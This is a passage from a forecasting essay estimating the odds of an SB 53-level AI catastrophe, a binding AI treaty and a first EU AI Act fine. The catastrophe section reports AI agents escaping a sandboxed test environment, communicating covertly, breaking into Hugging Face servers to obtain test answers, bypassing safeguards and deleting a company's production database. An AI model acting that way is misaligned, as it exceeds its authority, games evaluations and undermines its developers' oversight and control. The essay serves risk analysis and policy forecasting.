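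If incidents that harm twice as many people are half as common, lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 doubles the rate.

### Has it already happened?

Automated systems have already caused disasters of this size. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor readings, and the crashes killed 189 and 157 people. That software followed fixed rules, unlike a frontier model.

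Trading algorithms are a weaker case. Knight Capital's faulty trading program lost the firm more than $400 million in 2012, which is below the threshold. Automated trading contributed to the flash crash of 2010, in which shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value, but they regained most of it within the hour, and the crash wouldn't count under New York's law anyway.

The hardest case is the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while a UN mission later counted 157. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system which relies on Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

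Accounts of Claude's part in the strike differ. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports former officials' view that analysts had failed to record that part of a military compound had become a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's later reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry, which found outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI. Neither account shows that an AI system chose the target alone. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

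Minab meets SB 53's threshold for deaths but probably not its conditions on conduct, because commanders say people made the final decisions and nobody has claimed the model escaped control. The exclusion for lawful government activity may not apply, since the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Whether Minab counts therefore depends mainly on whether the human review was meaningful.

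In *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’*, McGee (2026) wrote in July that such deaths had not yet happened, unless one counted military uses or suicides that chatbots may have made more likely. The suicides would not meet SB 53's definition because they are separate incidents.

On the available evidence, therefore, no event has met SB 53's definition, but Minab counts as one case of the broader event, an AI system contributing to more than 50 deaths. If we count Minab as one occurrence in four years and keep the imagined occurrence in the time-invariant rule, the chance of another such event within a year is 36%.

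### The next twelve months by several routes

The forecast period runs from the end of November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the end of November 2027. The table applies the earlier rules to the event described in SB 53.

| Route | Working | Chance within twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant rule, from ChatGPT in 2022 | 1/(4 + 1) | 20% |
| Time-invariant rule, from 2012 | 1/(14 + 1) | 6.7% |
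| Time-invariant rule, from 1956 | 1/(70 + 1) | 1.4% |
| Same rule from 2022, exposure doubling yearly | 16/(15 + 16) | 52% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 100, constant exposure | 1/(100 + 4) | 1.0% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 100, exposure doubling yearly | 16/(99 + 15 + 16) | 12% |

In the rows with doubling, the four years so far contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of exposure, and the next year will add 16.

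The two earliest start dates, 1956 and 2012, are easy to reject. In 2012 a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but no program of that time, let alone of 1956, could have planned a cyberattack or helped an expert build a weapon, so the good record of such programs is hardly evidence about today's models. A strict reading of SB 53 would start the count when the first model passed 10^26 operations, which was after 2022. If that happened early in 2025, the time-invariant rule gives 36%.

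A late start date is right, but it makes the estimate depend mostly on the flat prior, which gives too much weight to high rates. Yearly doubling makes that prior even less believable. After the first quiet year, the two together would have given only a 1 in 15 chance of three more quiet years. So the 20%, 36% and 52% estimates are too high, unless other evidence supports them.

The 1% estimate has the opposite fault. A low first-year chance is reasonable for the chatbots of 2022, which could do little except write text. But constant exposure would mean that the agents of 2026 are no more dangerous than those chatbots, even though they run programs and use the internet for hours without supervision. A late start date, a low prior and growing exposure are the easiest assumptions to defend, and the last row uses all three.

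### How fast has exposure grown?

The best unit of exposure would be a task in which an AI agent can act on outside systems without someone approving each step. The disclosures of 2026 count incidents instead, and that count depends on how thoroughly companies search their logs. A forecaster can't use the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm reports, to measure agent activity either, because it includes cases that don't involve agents. It had reached incident 1,697 by September 2026, and that entry concerns a police officer who allegedly misused a licence-plate reader to track a woman.

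Agent activity has grown fast, since agents barely existed in 2022 and hundreds of them took part in a single attack in 2026. But agents running the same model under the same safeguards are not independent trials, because they may all fail for the same reason, like vaccine doses from a contaminated batch. The number of independent trials has therefore probably grown more slowly than the number of agents.

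Growth in cybercrime losses gives a rough lower estimate of growth in AI exposure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites FBI figures of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year. These losses come mostly from ordinary crimes, so AI exposure has probably grown faster.

The next table shows how the estimate depends on growth and on the first-year chance.

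| Chance in the first year | Constant exposure | 50% growth a year | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 2.9% | 12% | 27% | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 12% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 7.2% |

With yearly doubling, a first-year chance of 1 in 30 would have meant an even chance of a catastrophe within five years of ChatGPT's release, which seems too high for the systems of 2022. A first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 would have meant an even chance within about ten years, which allows for little of the rapid improvement that developers were already aiming for. The middle two rows, with growth between 50% and 100%, give estimates from 1.6% to 12%.

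These calculations assume a constant risk per unit of exposure. The incidents of 2026 matter because more capable agents could raise that risk and better safeguards could lower it.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were involved. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of unreleased models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got around the restrictions, communicated through unapproved channels, and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

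California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected the models or applications it hosts.

More cases followed. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to communicate. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover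 or disclose them. Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had broken into places where they should not have been, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR, the state claims OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of the 80-plus cases public, about a third. Missing reports matter less for the catastrophe itself, because someone would notice 50 deaths. But people might take months to learn that an AI system had contributed, as they did after Minab.

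The Hugging Face attack seems to meet SB 53's conditions on conduct, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and the agents evaded their developer's controls. What it lacked was harm on the required scale. For a catastrophe of this kind, four things have to happen:

1. An agent exceeds its authority.

2. It gets into a system outside its developer's control.

3. A failure of that system could injure dozens of people or cost $1 billion.

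4. The agent causes such a failure, and nobody stops it in time.

The first step now seems common. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reports that the two companies are reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed safeguards or took unauthorised actions. The second step has happened at several companies. The evidence for the last two steps is thin. In April a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. An agent can therefore do real damage without intending an attack, but the damage in this case was far below the threshold.

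Suppose that next year brings 100 serious losses of control. For the chance of a catastrophe to be 5%, each would need about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one. For it to be 20%, each would need about a 1 in 450 chance. The 80 known losses of control had a 96% chance of passing without a catastrophe if the rate was 1 in 2,000, and an 84% chance if it was 1 in 450, so they hardly help us choose between the two estimates. Tens of thousands of harmless incidents would help more, but only if they were serious enough to have had some chance of causing a catastrophe.

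The incidents do rule out one reason for optimism, that agents would stay inside their test environments. How far the incidents should move the estimate depends on how many escapes the forecaster had expected, as with the near misses at the chemical plants.

### Published forecasts

The closest recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Respondents estimated the chance of an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 70%, and the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters both thought that, if the event occurs, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031.

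Multiplying the experts' figures gives a probability of about 16% by 2031, and multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives 18%. The product of two medians is only approximate, but we can compare it with other forecasts.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. That same month, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a prediction market with a similar threshold, gave a 25% chance by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027.

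| Forecast | Threshold | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 3% to 4% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 8% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 23% |
| Manifold, 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 27% for 2027, if none by the end of 2026 |

The yearly figures assume a constant hazard rate, except for Manifold's, which comes from its forecasts for successive years.

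The much lower financial threshold explains part of the gap between the panel's estimate and the 23% and 27% estimates, since a faulty software update could cost $1 billion far more easily than $100 billion. But it can't explain the whole gap. Metaculus also gave twice the panel's yearly chance for a larger disaster, so the groups evidently disagree about AI as well as about definitions.

None of these forecasts uses SB 53's list of conduct. The panel most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An error by a properly supervised model wouldn't meet SB 53's definition, and neither would a lawful American military operation. The platforms' 23% and 27% should therefore come down substantially for this event. The panel's 3% to 4% should come down for the same reason, but it should also go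 up because SB 53's financial threshold is a hundredth of the panel's.

Experts in an MIT study gave much higher figures. They thought 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But the risks surely overlap, and the vague third criterion may account for some of the answers, so these figures are a poor basis for estimating the probability of an event that can be clearly identified and counted.

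Even experienced forecasters disagree widely about the chance of an AI calamity. Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave estimates ranging from 1% to 40%, with a combined estimate of 9.7%.

### The sceptical and the alarmed reading

Sceptics can point out that nobody was hurt when hundreds of agents with unusual hacking skills spent more than two days inside or attacking another company's systems. Machine contrasts the agents that took over an obscure wiki with the human saboteurs who attacked Germany's power infrastructure at about the same time. When outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI was responsible. Investigators traced the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK. In *AI agent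 incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) finds the count alarming but notes that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

People who are more alarmed by the same incidents stress how quickly the agents are improving. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reports such a warning from a scientific panel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. That window closes in September 2027, before the end of the forecast period.

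The agents have done little damage so far, as the sceptics say, but the sceptics' argument also needs a roughly constant hazard rate, and the agents' abilities are changing too fast to assume one. Amodei's warning is about what a swarm could do, not how likely it is to do it. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get test answers, and a more capable agent with the same aim might have no reason to disable a hospital or a power grid, though it could still do so by accident, as the PocketOS agent's mistake suggests. The alarmed reading therefore justifies assuming fast growth in exposure, but not returning to the flat prior.

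### An estimate, and what would change it

A reasonable estimate of the probability of an incident that meets SB 53's definition by the end of November 2027 is about 5%, with a range of 2% to 15%. In the exposure table, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 with 50% growth and a first-year chance of 1 in 300 with doubling both give about 5%. The top of the range allows for agents becoming more dangerous per task. A probability of 20% to 35% is more plausible for the broader event of an AI system contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, including through military use and supervised errors.

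The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab could change the estimate quickly. If it shows that nobody meaningfully reviewed the target, and a court or the government accepts that the strike was unlawful, there would be a strong case that the first catastrophe has already happened. Because the prior already includes one imagined occurrence, adding a real one would roughly double the estimate for the next.

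Medium-sized losses would also inform the estimate. Suppose that incidents ten times as costly are a tenth as common. Three unauthorised actions by AI agents in one year, each costing at least $100 million, would then suggest a rate of about 0.3 a year for losses above $1 billion, or a 26% chance of at least one within a year. An agent that disrupted a hospital or a power grid, even briefly, should raise the estimate too, because it would have completed the third step.

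Better counts could raise or lower the estimate. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If serious escapes became rarer while agents did more work, that would be good evidence that safeguards were improving, and the estimate should fall.

If the first-year chance was 1 in 100 and exposure doubles every year, the chance of a catastrophe in the following twelve months would rise from 12% to 20% even after another year without one, because the extra exposure would outweigh the reassurance from that year.

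## Worked estimate: the first binding AI treaty

In one sense, the first binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI. Countries that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

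But the convention does not bind anyone yet. Signing a treaty usually shows only that a country intends to join. The treaty's obligations begin after the country has ratified it, often with a vote in parliament, and enough other countries have ratified it for it to enter into force. As Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

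On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl) listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member, so the convention still needs four more, including three from members. Claims that it took effect in November 2025 are wrong, since nobody had ratified it by then.

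If "binding" means that some government has legal obligations under the treaty, the event has not happened yet. When it does, it may disappoint people who hoped for control of the most powerful AI systems, because the convention doesn't limit their development or cover national defence, and China has not signed it. The table therefore also lists some stricter events.

| Event | Status in early December 2026 |
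|---|---|
| Governments adopt a legally binding text on AI | Happened in May 2024 |
| A treaty on AI enters into force | Not yet, with one of five ratifications |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons enters into force | Not yet, with no agreement to negotiate a binding text |
| A binding AI agreement between the United States and China enters into force | Not yet, though the two governments are discussing AI risks |
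| A treaty binding both countries limits the development of the most powerful AI | Not yet |

Each event still needs careful wording. A treaty on autonomous weapons may not count as an AI treaty, because not all such weapons use AI (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). An agreement titled "memorandum" can be a treaty under international law if it is in writing and the states intend it to be legally binding.

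The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not count, because it is voluntary and companies can't make treaties. The Antalya pledge on AI's environmental effects is also voluntary, so it does not count either, although Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) reports that 11 governments have signed it.

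### What the start dates give

The time-invariant rule, t/(T + t), gives very different probabilities for a binding US-China agreement depending on the start date. The table covers the 49 months from the start of December 2026 to the end of 2030.

| Start date | Months without an agreement | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth conference, 1956 | 845 | 5% |
| First UN discussion of autonomous weapons, 2013 | 162 | 23% |
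| First formal meeting of UN experts on autonomous weapons, November 2017 | 109 | 31% |
| AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 37 | 57% |
| Announcement of a US-China dialogue on AI, September 2026 | 2 | 96% |

The 1956 start date is too early, because no government was considering an AI treaty then. The 2013 date comes from Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, but the UN talks of 2013 and 2017 concerned weapons, not AI in general. The Bletchley summit is the most defensible start, because the United States and China signed a declaration there about the risks of the most advanced AI.

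Even so, 57% is not a credible forecast. The same rule gives a 2.6% chance that an agreement will be in force by the end of this month, even though the two governments have not begun to negotiate one. It would also give 57% for an agreement on any other subject they first discussed in November 2023, whether or not they wanted one.

A prior from a comparable case gives a lower figure. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and 14 years later a treaty limiting nuclear tests bound both superpowers. Taking 14 years as the median wait implies a first-year chance of 1 in 15, and after three years without an agreement the chance over the next four is

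4/(15 + 3 + 3) = 19%.

This estimate is probably too high, because it rests on one case that ended in a treaty. More seriously, it and all the figures in the table treat a treaty as something that happens by chance, like an accident.

### Why a treaty is not like an accident

Unlike an accident, a treaty has to be chosen by governments, usually in stages that outsiders can follow. Before the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention, for instance, the European Parliament backed the step by 455 votes to 101, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. The stage a treaty has reached is therefore much better evidence than the number of years without one. A treaty next month is almost impossible if no talks have begun, but it may be likely if every government involved has signed and most have ratified, even after decades of waiting.

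Political pressure can also change the chances quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 and made little progress for years. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war in October 1962. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow took 11 days to agree on a ban covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and it entered into force that October. At the start of July, the time-invariant rule would have given only about a 7% chance of a test ban within four months.

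A more useful estimate separates the process into five stages: a mandate to negotiate a binding text, an agreed text, signature, ratification and entry into force. The table shows how long some treaties took. It combines the last two stages because ratifications bring a treaty into force.

| Treaty | Mandate or first talks to agreed text | Agreed text to signature | Signature to entry into force |
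|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | 4.7 years | 11 days | 2 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 2.5 years | Same day | 15 months |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban, 1996 | 2.6 years | 2 weeks | Not in force after 30 years |
| Council of Europe's AI convention, 2024 | 2 years | 4 months | Not in force after 27 months |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States and China. Both signed it on the first day, but neither has ratified it. A US-China AI treaty could stall in the same way after the hardest negotiations were over. Even a treaty that takes effect may not bind both countries. China joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991, more than two years after it took effect.

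Some agreements take effect the day they are signed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline this way, in a memorandum signed in June 1963. American presidents can make binding agreements of this kind without the two-thirds Senate vote that a formal treaty requires.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention is at the ratification stage, so when it enters into force depends mainly on how soon four more ratifications arrive. Three earlier Council of Europe conventions had the same threshold. The cybercrime convention entered into force 2.6 years after it opened for signature, the counterfeit medicines convention after 4.2 years and the match-fixing convention after 5.0 years. If the AI convention takes as long as the match-fixing convention, it will enter into force around September 2029.

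Those three all succeeded, however. A 1998 convention on environmental crime needed only three ratifications and never entered into force.

The AI convention enters into force at least three months after its fifth ratification, so that ratification has to come by August 2030 for the convention to be in force by the end of that year. At a constant rate of one ratification every 27 months, the chance of meeting that deadline is only 9%. But countries often need years to prepare. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, still has to analyse the convention and adapt its own laws, according to the news site Meta.mk. The small number of ratifications in the first two years is therefore only weak evidence that there will be few in the next four. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed, and only three of them need to ratify, along with one other country or organisation. A chance of about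 80% seems reasonable.

### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members hold a review conference every five years. Before the latest one, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

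The conference ended on 21 November 2026, and the talks still lack a mandate for a binding text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

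About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a protocol.

Optimism at this stage has been misplaced before. In December 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the previous review conference it was confident that countries would find a path to a binding instrument the next year. Five years later they still had not agreed to negotiate one.

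Timing is a further obstacle. If the experts finish in November 2028 and members adopt a binding protocol at once, 25 months will remain before the end of 2030. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 countries have consented to it, so those 20 would have to consent within 19 months. The protocols on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war each took more than 27 months to get 20 consents. If the chance of a binding text by late 2028 is 10%, and the chance that it then enters into force by the end of 2030 is 30%, this route contributes only 3%.

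Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, without the countries that object. Canada began such a process for landmines in October 1996, and a ban entered into force 29 months later. A similar ban on cluster munitions took 41 months. Enough states support rules on autonomous weapons to try this. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed a UN committee's call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument.

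Suppose there is a 25% chance that they begin separate talks by the end of 2027, a 60% chance that such talks produce a text within two years, and a 50% chance that the treaty then takes effect by the end of 2030. Multiplying these gives 7.5%, which brings the total to about 10%. A treaty made this way might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and China, for example, never joined the landmine ban.

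### The United States and China

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

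The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In China's account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

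On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had said what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Two months earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His position may be shifting, but the two governments have not yet agreed to negotiate a binding text.

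An agreement on reporting incidents is the most likely to become binding, because it would not require the US or China to slow down. But the technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

The table shows the estimated chance of any binding US-China agreement mainly about AI, including one on reporting incidents. Each percentage is conditional on the earlier stages being complete.

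| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments agree to negotiate a binding text | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| They agree on the text | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Both sign it | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| It enters into force by the end of 2030 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| All four | 2% | 7% | 22% |

The first percentage is low because neither government has offered to accept legal obligations. It is not lower because there will be four more years of AI incidents and a new American president in January 2029. The second is limited by the time available. Talks for most of the treaties above took two to three years, and at that pace new talks would have to begin by about early 2028 to leave time for the later stages. The last percentage is a compromise between the hotline, which took effect at once, and the comprehensive test ban, which never has.

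Estimating by stages can easily give too low a probability. A forecaster who thinks each step looks unlikely today might give all four steps a 25% chance, which multiplies to about 0.4%. But governments that have agreed to negotiate a binding text have usually decided that they want one, so the later steps should get much higher percentages.

The table also shows how news should change the estimate. If the two governments agreed to negotiate a binding text, the central estimate would rise from 7% to 29%. An agreed text would raise it to 59%. Another year without a mandate to negotiate should lower the estimate from the current 7%, mostly because less time would remain.

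Limits on the development of the most powerful AI are much less likely. If one in five binding US-China agreements included them, the chance by the end of 2030 would be between 1% and 2%. It should not be zero, because the partial test ban shows that a frightening enough incident could lead both governments to agree within months.

Two published judgements also support a low estimate, though neither gives a probability. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 30%, so these judgements don't help to choose between 2% and 22%.

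On 1 December 2026, EU ministers urged the bloc to start work on a global AI safety agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December and that a larger dialogue is due in May 2027. These meetings could build support for a mandate, but calls for an agreement don't complete a stage, so they should change the estimates very little.

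### The first fine under the EU's AI Act

The same method works for other firsts that an institution has to decide on, such as the first fine on a provider of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It is easier to define the event by the date the European Commission announces the fine than by the date the company's appeals run out. The count should start on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose such fines, not in 2024, when the Act became law.

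After four months without a fine, the time-invariant rule gives a 75% chance of one within the next year. That is far too high, because the Commission first has to open a case, investigate, let the company respond and reach a decision. The Commission opened cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law it enforces, and fined them 13 months later. Its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act took almost two years to end in a fine.

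A case opened in December 2026 would therefore end in a fine between about January and December 2028. If the Commission has a 40% chance of opening a case by the end of 2027, and such a case has a 50% chance of ending in a fine by the end of 2029, the chance of a first fine by then through this route is 20%. The 50% allows for companies that avoid a fine by changing their practices. If the Commission opened a case tomorrow, the estimate would rise to at least 50%.
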